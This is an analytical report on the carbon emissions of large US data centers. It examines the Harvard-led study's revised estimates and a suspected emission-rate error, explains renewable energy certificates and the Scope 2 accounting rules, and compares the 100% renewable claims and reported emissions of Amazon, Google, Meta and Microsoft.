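A hypothetical data center uses 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, of which 120,000 come from gas, 60,000 from nuclear and 20,000 from wind. If the gas plant emits 0.4 metric tons per megawatt-hour, the data center's electricity produces 48,000 metric tons of emissions. The nuclear plant and the wind farm add no emissions, but their electricity counts toward the 200,000 megawatt-hours. The carbon intensity is 48,000 ÷ 200,000, which is 0.24 metric tons per megawatt-hour, or 240 grams per kilowatt-hour.

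For the real facilities, EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives a published carbon intensity of 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, which matches 25.7 million metric tons divided by 81.8 TWh. At that rate, a facility of median capacity would be responsible for about 57,000 metric tons a year.

The range of 21 to 31 million metric tons comes entirely from the load scenarios. Multiplying 314 grams per kilowatt-hour by 68 TWh gives the low end, and multiplying it by 99 TWh gives the high end. The range does not include uncertainty in the carbon intensity. If the true intensity were 5% higher, the central estimate would rise by about 1.3 million metric tons.

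### Why some reports say 28 million

The "26 million" and "28 million" figures are the same estimate, the first in metric tons and the second in short tons. A metric ton is 1,000 kilograms, or about 2,205 pounds, while the short ton, often used in the US, is 2,000 pounds. Multiplying 25.7 million metric tons by 1.102 gives 28.3 million short tons.

*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), an Associated Press story that many outlets carried, gives both numbers with their units. PBS News republished the story as *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026), with a summary that gives only "28.3 million tons".

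A third number, 31 million metric tons, is the top of the study's range, not its estimate in different units. The study calculated it by assuming that all 403 facilities run as hard as a group that does a lot of AI training. Emily Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter Heated, presented it as the study's estimate.

Atkin also called the figure a massive undercount. The study does leave out many US hyperscale data centers. The International Energy Agency's figures imply electricity use of roughly 120 TWh for all of them. At the same carbon intensity as the data centers in the study, total emissions would be about 38 million metric tons.

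### Denmark, Michigan and 2018

Denmark emitted 25.57 million metric tons of CO2 in 2024, according to World Bank data that EconoTimes cites. The study's central estimate is about 0.5% higher, a tiny gap compared with its range of 21 to 31 million tons. It is accurate to say "about as much as Denmark", but the study isn't precise enough to support "more than Denmark".

Borenstein and McDermott write that the data centers emitted more than Denmark, while the summary in another copy of their story, WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), uses "as much". Readers who compare the data centers' 28.3 million short tons with Denmark's 25.57 million metric tons without converting the units would wrongly conclude that the data centers emitted 11% more.

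The comparison covers only CO2. Denmark also emits methane and nitrous oxide, much of it from farming, so the Associated Press story's phrase "heat-trapping gas" is too broad.

Dominici told the Associated Press that the emissions were also equivalent to those "of an entire state like Michigan". This looks like a slip. Michigan emits well over 100 million metric tons of CO2 a year from energy, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The study's comparison with Michigan was about electricity use.

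The total of 25.7 million metric tons is a little over 0.5% of US emissions in 2023, based on the February draft by Guidi and colleagues, which equated 52 million metric tons with 1.1%. This share is smaller than the facilities' 1.8% share of US electricity because most of the country's CO2 comes from cars, factories, furnaces and other sources outside the power sector.

The new central figure is about 2.4 times the 10.5 million metric tons that Siddik and colleagues estimated for 2018, and the range is two to three times that estimate. Seven years of construction separate the two estimates, so the difference doesn't mean the earlier study was wrong by that much.

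Electricity use grew even faster, to 3.6 times the 2018 figure. The 2018 emissions work out to about 460 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 314 now. A cleaner grid explains about half of that drop. The average for all US electricity fell from roughly 450 grams in 2018 to 370 in 2023, mostly because gas, wind and solar replaced coal. The rest probably comes from differences in the two studies' methods and lists of buildings.

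### Three sets of numbers

The 2026 versions of the paper all cover the same 403 facilities from May 2024 to April 2025.

| Version | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million metric tons) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Comparison with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February draft | 94 | more than 52 | about 561 (calculated) | 52% above |
| June preprint | 82 (68–99) | 44.6 (37–54) | 545 | 48% above; 90% of demand on dirtier-than-average grids |
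| November paper | 82 (68–99) | 25.7 (21–31) | 314 | 10% below; about a quarter of demand on dirtier-than-average grids |

Two documented changes account for the drop in the emissions estimate from February to June. The team lowered the facility-load coefficient from 0.663 to 0.58, which reduced the estimate to about 46 million metric tons. Replacing the 2022 power-plant data with 2023 data then reduced it to 44.6 million.

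Neither change can explain the much larger drop from June to November. The central electricity estimate stayed at 82 TWh and the fossil share at 54%, yet the emissions estimate fell by 42%. Only the figure for CO2 per kilowatt-hour could have changed enough to cause that drop.

The 2024 preprint by Guidi and colleagues gave an even higher total, 105 million tons of CO2 equivalent. That total covers 2,132 data centers of all kinds in an earlier year and includes other greenhouse gases, so it isn't an earlier estimate of the 25.7 million figure.

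### Checking the intensity against the fuel mix

Anyone can check the intensity with two more numbers. Energy Information Administration data for 2023 put the average US coal plant at about 1,045 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and the average gas plant at about 435. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants emit essentially none when they run. With 38.2% of the electricity from gas and 15.2% from coal, the calculation is:

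(0.382 × 435) + (0.152 × 1,045) = 166 + 159 = 325 grams per kilowatt-hour

Oil and other fossil fuels add about 5 grams. The table applies the same calculation to PJM and to the whole country.

| Electricity supply | Gas | Coal | Intensity expected from the mix (g/kWh) | Reported intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 facilities | 38.2% | 15.2% | 325 | 314 (November), 545 (June) |
| PJM | 45.5% | 13.8% | 342 | 536 (June) |
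| United States, 2023 | 43% | 16% | 354 | 348 |

The method has an error of about 2% for the country as a whole. Its result is also within 4% of the November figure, and some difference is natural because the plants near data centers are not exactly average. But the result is far from both June figures.

For emissions to average 545 grams per kilowatt-hour with only 54% of the electricity from fossil fuels, the fossil plants would have to emit about 1,010 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, almost as much as a typical coal plant. About 94% of the fossil power would have to come from coal, but that share is 28% in the preprint's fuel mix.

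The 2018 estimate is another reason to doubt the June figure. Emissions per unit of data centers' electricity would have had to rise by almost a fifth, from 460 to 545 grams, while the national grid's fell by almost a fifth.

Guidi and colleagues noticed in the June preprint that their carbon intensity figure was higher than estimates for data centers in general, and suggested this was because hyperscale facilities were concentrated in regions with dirtier grids. That can't be the explanation, because dirtier grids would also show up in the facilities' fuel mix, which has less coal than the national average.

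### The likely cause is a "combustion" rate

eGRID includes more than one kind of emission rate for a region. The total output rate divides the region's emissions by all the electricity its plants generate. The combustion rate divides the same emissions by only the electricity that comes from burning fuel. It is useful for comparing how dirty two regions' fuel-burning plants are, but it overstates the emissions of a customer who also gets nuclear, hydro, wind or solar power.

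In the invented region, the total output rate is 240 grams per kilowatt-hour. The combustion rate is 48,000 metric tons divided by the gas plant's 120,000 megawatt-hours, or 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Applying the combustion rate to all of the data center's electricity treats every kilowatt-hour as if it came from gas, and gives 80,000 metric tons instead of 48,000.

The June preprint strongly suggests that this happened. When comparing the 2022 and 2023 plant data, Guidi and colleagues give 536 grams as the "PJM combustion CI" (carbon intensity). Elsewhere, they use the same figure for PJM's ordinary carbon intensity.

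PJM's fuel mix also suggests that the preprint's rate of 536 grams per kilowatt-hour covers only fossil-fuel generation. Gas and coal plants supply 59.3% of PJM's electricity and contribute an expected 342 grams for each kilowatt-hour generated in the region. Dividing 342 by 0.593 gives about 577 grams per kilowatt-hour of gas and coal power. The preprint's figure is 7% lower, a gap that could easily arise if PJM's gas plants are more efficient than the national average. If the rate covered all generation, there would be no comparable explanation for the gap between 342 and 536.

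The national totals are also consistent with this explanation. If the June calculation treated all the electricity as coming from burning fuel, multiplying its result by the fossil share should roughly correct it. That gives 44.6 million × 0.539, or 24.0 million metric tons, close to the published 25.7 million. An exact match would be surprising, because the power mix and emission rates vary between regions and some plants burn biomass.

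The formulas in the June preprint are correct. They include every plant's electricity in the division, so applying them as written would have produced an intensity near 325 grams. The error was therefore probably in the data or the code. For example, a table of combustion rates may have no entry for a nuclear plant or a wind farm, and a program that skips blank entries would average only the remaining plants.

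This explanation is inferred from the numbers, not taken from the researchers. The other obvious explanations don't account for the drop. Changing the year of the plant data moved the June total by only about 3%. Counting the companies' renewable energy contracts would have lowered the emissions figure, but Dominici says the published method still uses the mix of power plants in each regional grid.

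### What changes from state to state

The error would have been largest in regions with a lot of carbon-free power, so it affected the comparison between states as well as the total. These figures for five states, from the June preprint, help explain the error, but the emissions and intensities are out of date.

| State | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 in June (million metric tons) | Intensity in June (g/kWh) |
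|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 21.0 | 11.5 | 535 |
| Oregon | 11.0 | 4.9 | 440 |
| Ohio | 9.0 | 4.7 | 535 |
| Iowa | 7.0 | 4.6 | 645 |
| Wyoming | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1,035 |

Oregon's figure of 440 grams is the strangest. It would fit a region that got nearly all its power from gas plants, but Oregon's data centers are in a region with some of the largest hydroelectric dams in the United States. Wyoming's 1,035 grams is about the rate for coal alone, though the state also has many wind farms. Both figures make sense as combustion rates, which count only the electricity generated by burning fuel.

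Multiplying PJM's 536 grams by its 60% fossil share gives a corrected intensity of about 322 grams. At that rate, Virginia's facilities would be responsible for about 6.8 million metric tons rather than 11.5 million, and Ohio's for about 2.9 million rather than 4.7 million. These are rough estimates and do not come from the published paper.

They fit the known published results. Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026) reports that Virginia, Iowa and Ohio account for about half of the 25.7 million metric tons. With 9.7 million from Virginia and Ohio, Iowa would need to contribute about 3 million, which is reasonable for a region that burns a lot of coal. Oregon ranked second in emissions in June but isn't among the three states the article names, although its facilities use more electricity than Iowa's or Ohio's. A corrected calculation that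 counts Oregon's hydropower would explain its absence.

The correction can also explain why the share of demand on dirtier-than-average grids fell from 90% to about a quarter. It puts PJM's carbon intensity slightly below the national average, while MISO in the Midwest and the Southwest Power Pool in the Plains still burn enough coal to be above it. In the June preprint, those two regions account for 15.5 TWh of the facilities' demand, or 19% of the total. A few smaller coal-heavy regions, such as Wyoming's, could bring the share to about a quarter.

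### The claim that data centers' power is 48% dirtier

The 2024 preprint by Guidi and colleagues put the carbon intensity of data centers' electricity 48% above the US average. The February 2026 draft raised this to 52%, and the June 2026 preprint returned to 48%. But in the published figures, the carbon intensity is 314 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 10% below the US total output average of 348 grams reported by EconoTimes.

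If the June intensity was a combustion rate, the comparison was also unfair, because it set data centers' emissions per kilowatt-hour of fuel-burning generation against the national average of 370 grams for all generation. Fuel-burning plants generate only about 60% of US electricity, so the national combustion rate would be roughly 600 grams. The figure of 545 grams is also about 10% below that rate.

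The same check suggests that the 2024 total of 105 million tons, like the June figure, is probably much too high. An intensity 48% above average would be about 550 grams per kilowatt-hour. With 56% of the electricity coming from fossil fuels, nearly all of the fossil power would have to come from coal to reach that level.

The published intensity is 10% below the average of 348 grams per kilowatt-hour that EconoTimes reports, and 15% below the average of 370 in the June preprint, which came from a different dataset. The gap is modest, but closing it would take a fairly large error. If the estimates for all other regions were right, the carbon intensity of the electricity PJM's data centers use would have to be about 74 grams per kilowatt-hour higher than the estimate of 322.

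So the facilities' locations appear to make their electricity slightly cleaner than average. A separate analysis by emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that past changes in where companies located data centers had reduced carbon emissions by 4% from what they would otherwise have been. This supports the published figure only indirectly, because it measures a change over time rather than a difference from the national average.

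Dominici writes that where a data center is built affects its climate impact "almost as much as what it does", and the difference between Wyoming and Oregon supports this. Across the industry, however, emLab attributed about 97% of the projected increase in data centers' carbon emissions from 2024 to 2030 to higher electricity use, and only 3% to changes in location.

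## How renewable purchases become a claim of 100% renewable power

The Harvard-led team gave companies no direct credit for buying renewable power, but companies count it in their own accounts by collecting certificates.

### One megawatt-hour from a wind farm

Suppose a wind farm in west Texas sends one megawatt-hour to the grid on a March night. The wind farm's meter reading goes to a tracking system, a database that issues one renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour. The certificate has a serial number and records which plant generated the power and when.

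The wind farm can now sell the electricity and the certificate together to one buyer, or sell the electricity on the local market and the certificate to someone else. If it sells them separately, whoever buys the electricity can't call it renewable, because only the certificate's owner can make that claim.

A certificate can change hands several times. To make a claim with it, the owner has to retire it, or mark it as used in the database, so that nobody can sell or claim it again. *Voluntary Renewable Electricity Markets 101*, a presentation by the Center for Resource Solutions, a nonprofit that certifies green power, explains that retired certificates back up renewable claims and that every way of buying renewable power involves certificates. Utilities use the same databases to comply with state laws that require a minimum share of renewable power. Once a utility retires a certificate for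 that purpose, a tech company can't use it for its own claim.

Finally, the buyer enters the megawatt-hour in its emissions accounts. A buyer with a data center in Virginia can count one megawatt-hour of the electricity used there that year as wind power with zero emissions.

### Four ways to buy

A company can get certificates in several ways, which all appear the same in its accounts but differ greatly in cost and risk.

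The simplest option is to buy unbundled certificates, which come without electricity. EPA (2018), a guide for buyers from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that an organization can "self-bundle" these certificates with the grid power it already uses. A 36-megawatt data center uses an estimated 183,000 megawatt-hours a year, so covering a year's use at a hypothetical price of $3 per certificate would cost about $550,000. The buyer takes little risk because it can stop buying at any time. In a comparison of purchase options, EPA (2018) rates unbundled certificates among the easiest to buy but lowest for protection against changes in electricity prices.

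With a physical power purchase agreement (PPA), the company buys the electricity from a particular wind or solar farm, usually with the certificates. The EPA describes these as 10- to 20-year contracts that cover the project's start date, how it will deliver the power and the penalties for delivering too little. The farm and the customer must be in the same power market, so a data center in Virginia can't take delivery from a wind farm in Texas. A fixed price protects the buyer if market prices rise, but the buyer overpays if they fall. The buyer also needs another source of power when the wind drops, because it buys whatever a set generating capacity produces, according to a glossary in EPA (2018).

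A financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, does not deliver electricity to the company. The company keeps buying power from its usual supplier, while the wind farm sells its output on the wholesale market. The two agree on a fixed price, such as $30 per megawatt-hour. When the market price is $20, the company pays the wind farm the $10 difference. When it is $45, the wind farm pays the company $15. The wind farm ends up with $30 either way, and the company usually gets the certificates.

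For 183,000 megawatt-hours over a year, the company would lose $1.83 million if the market price averaged $20 and gain about $2.7 million if it averaged $45. The EPA comparison gives financial PPAs the top rating as a hedge, but how well they work depends on where the wind farm is. If electricity prices rose in Virginia and fell in Texas, a company with a data center in Virginia and a contract in Texas would lose money on both.

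A utility green tariff works much like a physical PPA, except that the customer buys through the utility. The Clean Energy Buyers Association's *Intro to Green Tariff Options* (2022) describes a version in which the utility contracts with a renewable generator and the customer pays the utility a contracted rate for the energy and certificates. That rate either replaces the standard electricity rate or is added to the bill as a separate line. State regulators must approve the program, and the customer pays the transaction costs so that the utility's other customers don't have to. The main risk is that the contracted rate turns out higher than the standard one.

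A company that has a long-term contract with a wind farm can count the power toward a renewable claim only if the contract includes the renewable energy certificates. If the wind farm sells the certificates to someone else, the company has helped pay for wind power but can't count it toward its claim.

### The current reporting rules

Most large companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The protocol's 2015 Scope 2 guidance contains the current rules for purchased electricity. The GHG Protocol held a public consultation on that guidance from October 2025 to January 2026 and is considering stricter rules about when and where plants must generate the clean power that companies count.

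The 2015 guidance requires a company that operates in a market with certificates or similar contracts to report two Scope 2 figures, one location-based and one market-based. The location-based figure uses the regional average "regardless of who has purchased what generation" (Green-e, 2025, a summary from a US certification program).

For the market-based figure, the company uses the first of these emission rates that is available for each megawatt-hour:

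1. The rate on a certificate, which is zero for wind and solar power.
2. The rate in a contract with a generator, if the power has no separate certificates.
3. The rate for the electricity that its utility or other supplier delivers.
4. The residual mix, which is the average rate for the power left over after removing everything that buyers have claimed.
5. The ordinary grid average.

If the company has no rate from its supplier, the calculation is:

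market-based emissions = sum of (MWh covered by each purchase × that purchase's emission rate) + (uncovered MWh × residual mix rate)

If nobody publishes a residual mix for the region, the company uses the grid average for the megawatt-hours its renewable purchases don't cover. It must also disclose that no residual mix was available, because using the grid average can lead to double counting.

The guidance has eight quality criteria for certificates and contracts. For example, the company or someone acting for it must retire the certificate, and the plant must have generated the power close to when the company used electricity. The power must also come from the same market as the company's operations, but the guidance treats the whole United States as one market. A Texas wind certificate can therefore count toward electricity used in Virginia, even though the main Texas grid has only a few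 small links to the rest of the country.

### Two results for one facility

Suppose the 36-megawatt data center, which uses about 183 GWh a year, is in PJM. At the rough corrected rate of 322 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.322 metric tons per megawatt-hour, its emissions are:

183,000 MWh × 0.322 = about 59,000 metric tons of CO2

This is the location-based figure, and it stays the same however many certificates the owner holds. If the owner retires certificates for 183 GWh of Texas wind power, the market-based figure is zero.

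If the owner retires certificates for only half that amount, the emissions total depends on the emission rate applied to the other 91,500 megawatt-hours. At the grid average of 322 grams per kilowatt-hour, they produce about 29,000 metric tons. The residual mix has a higher rate because it excludes renewable power that other buyers have claimed. According to the preprint, renewables supply 6.8% of PJM's electricity. If buyers had claimed all of it, the residual rate would be 322 ÷ (1 − 0.068), or about 345 grams per kilowatt-hour.

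| Texas wind certificates | Location-based (metric tons) | Market-based, using the grid average | Market-based, using the residual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59,000 | 59,000 | 63,000 |
| 91.5 GWh | 59,000 | 29,000 | 32,000 |
| 183 GWh | 59,000 | 0 | 0 |

If buyers also claimed all of PJM's nuclear power, almost all the remaining power would come from fossil fuels, and the residual mix would be much higher, at about 536 grams per kilowatt-hour. The owner with half the certificates would then report about 49,000 metric tons, only about a sixth less than the location-based figure.

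Companies that hold many certificates normally report location-based figures significantly higher than their market-based ones, but a company with none can report the opposite, as in the first row of the table. *Built at any cost*, an article in the British technology publication Computing, overstates this pattern by saying that location-based figures are always significantly higher.

### How two customers can count the same wind power

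The residual mix is supposed to stop other customers from counting wind power that someone has already claimed. In the invented region, gas, nuclear and wind plants generate 10 million megawatt-hours a year. The gas plants emit 2.4 million metric tons of CO2, so the region's average is 240 grams per kilowatt-hour.

A tech company in the region uses 1 million megawatt-hours and buys the certificates for all of the wind farm's 1 million megawatt-hours, so its market-based emissions are zero. The region's other customers use the remaining 9 million megawatt-hours. If they apply the regional average of 0.24 metric tons per megawatt-hour, they report 2.16 million metric tons.

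But the gas plants emitted 2.4 million metric tons, so 240,000 tons are missing from everyone's accounts. This is because the tech company counted the wind power as its own, and the other customers counted part of it again through the regional average.

The residual mix solves this because it is the 2.4 million metric tons divided by the 9 million megawatt-hours that nobody has claimed, or about 267 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the other customers report the full 2.4 million metric tons.

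The best-known US residual mix does not fully prevent double counting. It removes only the renewable sales that one program has certified, so renewable power from uncertified deals stays in the average. A company can therefore follow the rules and report zero emissions from its electricity while other customers nearby count some of the same wind power.

### Why the market-based method exists

Before 2015, companies reported a single Scope 2 figure under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Some used the grid's average emissions rate and others took credit for their green power purchases, so their totals were hard to compare. The 2015 guidance kept both methods and required companies to report both results.

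Defenders of the market-based method argue that companies should get credit for choosing cleaner power. The location-based method gives them almost none. Suppose the owner of the 36-megawatt facility paid for a new wind farm in PJM that generated as much electricity as the facility used. PJM's plants generate roughly 800 TWh a year, so the wind farm would lower the region's average emissions rate by less than 0.1%. The facility's location-based emissions would fall by less than 60 metric tons out of 59,000, while its market-based emissions would fall to zero. Defenders say the market-based credit gives companies a reason to sign the long contracts that help developers finance new projects.

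That is a good argument for rewarding contracts that get wind farms built, but a cheap certificate from an old wind farm earns the same credit. A company with a PPA and a customer on a utility's ordinary green power plan would both enter zero emissions in their accounts. An archived EPA table, *Green Power Supply Options*, lets both say that they use renewable electricity, but only the company with the PPA can also say that it "built a new project".

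The EPA also says that only a certificate's owner can claim the emissions attributes of the electricity, but that the owner generally cannot claim the electricity's effect on emissions from the regional grid.

### What "100% renewable" means

The 100% claims rest on annual matching, which compares only a company's total renewable purchases for the year with its total electricity use. Computing reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also match purchases to use globally, so extra purchases in places with plenty of clean power can make up for fossil power used elsewhere.

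Renewable purchases that match a facility's electricity use over a year can differ widely from it in any given hour. The 36-megawatt facility draws about 21 megawatts on average. A 60-megawatt wind farm that averages 35% of its full output would generate about the same amount of electricity in a year. But the wind farm might generate nearly three times what the facility needs on a windy night and nothing on a still evening, when the facility still draws 21 megawatts from other plants.

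If this wind farm always ran at either full power or zero, only 35% of the facility's electricity use would coincide with its output. Real wind farms often run at partial power, so the overlap would be higher, but still well short of 100%. Google also tracks how much of its electricity use it matches with carbon-free power hour by hour and location by location. It matched 66% that way in 2024, according to Computing, while its annual match was 100%.

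A 100% global match doesn't guarantee zero market-based emissions either. Suppose a company uses 100 GWh in the United States and 20 GWh in a country where it can't buy renewable power. It can claim a 100% match by buying 120 GWh of wind power in the United States. But US certificates don't count toward its Scope 2 emissions in the other country, because they come from a different market. If that country's grid averages 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the company still has to report 10,000 metric tons.

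Computing also raises the concern that companies have signed contracts for far more renewable capacity than is running. It argues that nobody can tell how much of Microsoft's matching claim reflects operating plants, because Microsoft doesn't publish how much capacity it has brought online. The complaint about transparency is fair, but unbuilt plants can't contribute to a match based on retired certificates, since tracking systems issue certificates only for power already generated. A company whose new wind farm is late can buy unbundled certificates from existing plants instead.

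The claim also covers only the electricity that the company counts as its own. Much of Oracle's cloud hardware is in data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Computing says Oracle's Scope 2 total therefore excludes the emissions from powering that hardware. If a company burns gas in its own turbines to power a data center, the emissions belong under Scope 1, which renewable energy certificates can't reduce.

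## What Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft claim and report

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all claim to match 100% of their annual electricity use with renewable energy. All four also publish location-based and market-based totals for their Scope 2 emissions. The location-based totals add up to about 55 million metric tons of CO2, and the market-based totals to about 9 million.

The numbers below come mostly from the companies' data tables and their accountants' letters. The Microsoft row uses the company's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The 2025 emissions of Google and Amazon come from two Ernst & Young letters, one for Alphabet and one for Amazon, both titled *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Google's electricity total comes from a trade-press article, New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption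 grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The Meta figures are a year older because the company's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) and *2025 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025) cover 2024.

| Company and period | Claims a 100% match since | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based Scope 2 (million metric tons) | Market-based Scope 2 (million metric tons) | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 2023 | No total in its carbon table | 21.8 | 3.7 | Market-based emissions fell from 5.5 in 2019 to 2.8 in 2023, then rose |
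| Google, 2025 | 2017 | 43.6 | 15.1 | 2.8 | Electricity use about 3.5 times its 2019 level |
| Meta, 2024 | 2020 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 0.001 | Electricity use up from 7.2 TWh in 2020 |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2025, on its current measure | 37.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | Electricity use up from 10.8 TWh and location-based emissions up from 4.3 in fiscal 2020 |

These totals also include small amounts of methane and other gases, which add less than 1% to Google's.

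Amazon is the least forthcoming of the four. It lists its market-based emissions total in the main table but gives the much larger location-based total only in a footnote to the accountants' letter. Its electricity use can be roughly estimated from Google's and Microsoft's location-based emissions, which work out to about 347 and 325 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the grids that serve Amazon are similar, it used roughly 63 to 67 TWh in 2025, more than either Google or Microsoft.

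### What counts toward the 100%

All four companies say, in nearly identical terms, that they match their electricity consumption with renewable energy. Amazon says it has matched all the electricity it consumed with "renewable energy sources" since 2023, seven years ahead of its original target. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) describes a match "on a global basis" every year since 2017. Microsoft (2026) claims to have matched its annual global consumption. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) uses the slightly broader phrase "clean and renewable energy", and GreenTech Lead's *Meta Platforms Sustainability Report 2025* dates the match to 2020.

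Amazon, Google and Microsoft all count renewable power already in the local grid mix toward their renewable-energy claims. A company that uses 100 megawatt-hours on a grid with 20% renewable power can therefore buy 80 megawatt-hours of wind power and claim a 100% match. It didn't buy renewable power to cover the other 20, and every other customer on that grid could count a share of the same dams and wind farms.

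This is one reason a company can report a 100% match and still have market-based emissions. Under the Scope 2 rules, the 20 megawatt-hours not covered by a purchase add 6 metric tons on a grid that averages 300 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Microsoft reports that its contracts and on-site generation covered 34.5 TWh, or 93%, of the 37.0 TWh of electricity it used in fiscal 2025. It covered the remaining 7% with renewable power from the grid mix.

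That 7% can't explain all of Microsoft's market-based emissions, though. Dividing 2.7 million metric tons by the uncovered 2.5 TWh gives almost 1,090 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is more than an average US coal plant emits. At the average carbon intensity of the regions where Microsoft reports the emissions, 2.7 million metric tons corresponds to about 6 TWh of electricity. Most likely, some purchases count toward the company's global match but not toward its Scope 2 total, because the wind or solar farm was in a different market from the data center.

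Microsoft reports 2.05 million metric tons of market-based emissions in Asia and only 1,232 tons in all of North America, where its location-based emissions were 6.3 million tons. Google similarly reports two-thirds of its market-based emissions in Asia-Pacific. Amazon's cloud business tries to buy renewable power on the grids where it uses electricity, but may buy certificates elsewhere when it decides that isn't feasible.

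Accountants have reviewed these numbers, which gives them some support, but not much. In Amazon's *2025 Renewable Energy Assurance* (2026), for example, the reviewers found no reason to change the 100% figure under the stated criteria. Such a review involves much less checking than a full examination, and it doesn't assess whether companies should count the grid's own renewable power.

### Why Microsoft's emissions rose tenfold

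Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 0.26 million metric tons in fiscal 2024 to 2.7 million in fiscal 2025. Its location-based emissions rose by only 21%, about as much as its electricity use, so most of the market-based increase came from a change in what the company bought and counted.

Until February 2025, Microsoft bought what it calls spot certificates, which are unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements for power from existing projects. With these, it matched all of its electricity use in fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024. Microsoft also tracked a stricter measure that excluded spot certificates but included the renewable part of the grid mix. That measure rose from 59% in fiscal 2023 to 78% in fiscal 2024 and 100% in fiscal 2025.

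The company then ended the purchases and stopped counting them in its accounts, saying it would put the money into long-term contracts and other investments. It acknowledged that the change might temporarily end its claim to be carbon neutral. Microsoft says Scope 2 now makes up 13% of its total emissions, up from nearly 2% a year earlier.

Microsoft deserves some credit for giving up a cheap way to report lower emissions. Its market-based total now reflects its long-term contracts more closely. But S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of the carbon-free capacity Microsoft has contracted is still being planned, so the company will have to rely on fossil-fuel plants for longer.

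Amazon's market-based emissions rose too, by 34% in 2025, while its renewable-energy match stayed at 100% for the third year. The company attributes the increase to data centers, electric delivery vehicles and the electrification of its buildings. Kara Hurst, its chief sustainability officer, said there isn't enough clean power because of delays in permitting and grid connections, according to Semafor's *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*.

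### Google's hourly score

Google calls its hour-by-hour, grid-by-grid measure a carbon-free energy score. Unlike the 100% match, it counts nuclear power as well as renewables.

Suppose a data center uses 20 megawatt-hours every hour, and the company has a contract with a wind farm on the same grid. In a windy hour the farm generates 30 megawatt-hours. The data center scores 100%, and the extra 10 megawatt-hours don't count. In the next hour the farm generates only 10. The other 10 come from the grid, which is 40% carbon-free, so they include 4 carbon-free megawatt-hours. The score for that hour is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

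Over the two hours, the data center scores 85%. Annual matching would give it 100%, because the wind farm generated 40 megawatt-hours and the data center used 40.

Google aims to match its electricity use with carbon-free power every hour in every region by 2030. Its global score on this measure rose from 64% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, then fell to 65% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). The average in Asia-Pacific was 13%. S&P Global reports that Google now acknowledges that achieving its climate ambition will take longer.

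Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, up 38% from about 30 TWh. ESG Dive described the 2025 score as nearly unchanged despite this growth. Because the percentage barely changed while total use rose, the electricity that was not carbon-free grew from about 10 TWh to almost 15 TWh, an increase of more than 40%. In the same year, Google's market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 3%.

The scores vary widely within the United States. Google Cloud lists these values for 2025, along with the carbon intensity of each local grid.

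| Google Cloud location | Hourly carbon-free score | Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa (two regions) | 88% and 84% | 432 and 417 |
| Dallas | 83% | 299 |
| Oregon | 83% | 98 |
| Los Angeles | 66% | 150 |
| Las Vegas | 65% | 360 |
| Northern Virginia | 57% | 343 |
| Columbus, Ohio | 57% | 343 |
| Georgia | 42% | 391 |
| Salt Lake City | 36% | 568 |
| South Carolina | 31% | 579 |

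Iowa scores higher than Oregon even though Iowa's grid emits more than four times as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour. This can happen because the score includes clean power that Google has contracted on the local grid. The score combines the location-based and market-based approaches, with much tighter limits on which purchases count.

Northern Virginia and Columbus have identical values because both are in PJM. The Harvard-led team put PJM's electricity at about 40% carbon-free, so Google's own contracts probably account for most of the other 17 points in its 57% score. By Google's own measure, 43% of its electricity in Northern Virginia, the country's biggest data center market, was not carbon-free.

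The score is the share of a data center's electricity that is carbon-free. Google Cloud describes it to customers, slightly inaccurately, as the average percentage of time their applications will run on carbon-free energy. A data center could score 57% even if part of its electricity came from fossil fuels in every hour of the year.

Google's 100% renewable-energy claim still rests on annual totals, as do the claims of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Full hourly matching is a goal for Google, but New Project Media wrongly describes it as something the company does instead of annual matching. Google began to change how it buys power in 2025 by using "granular certificates", which record the hour in which a plant generated the power, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

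### How the companies' totals compare with the study's

The four companies' location-based emissions total 55 million metric tons, more than twice the study's 25.7 million. The two totals cover different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure emissions from missing data centers or any other source.

The companies' totals are global and cover more than data centers, while some of the study's 403 US buildings belong to or serve other companies. The study period also ended earlier, in April 2025, while the Google and Amazon figures run to December 2025. That gap matters because electricity use is growing quickly, by 38% at Google's data centers in 2025.

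Google reports 11.7 million metric tons of location-based emissions in North America, 77% of its total, and Microsoft reports 6.3 million, 52% of its total. Together, they report 18 million. If North America's share of Amazon's and Meta's emissions is also roughly between 52% and 77%, the four companies' North American emissions are about 32 to 39 million metric tons.

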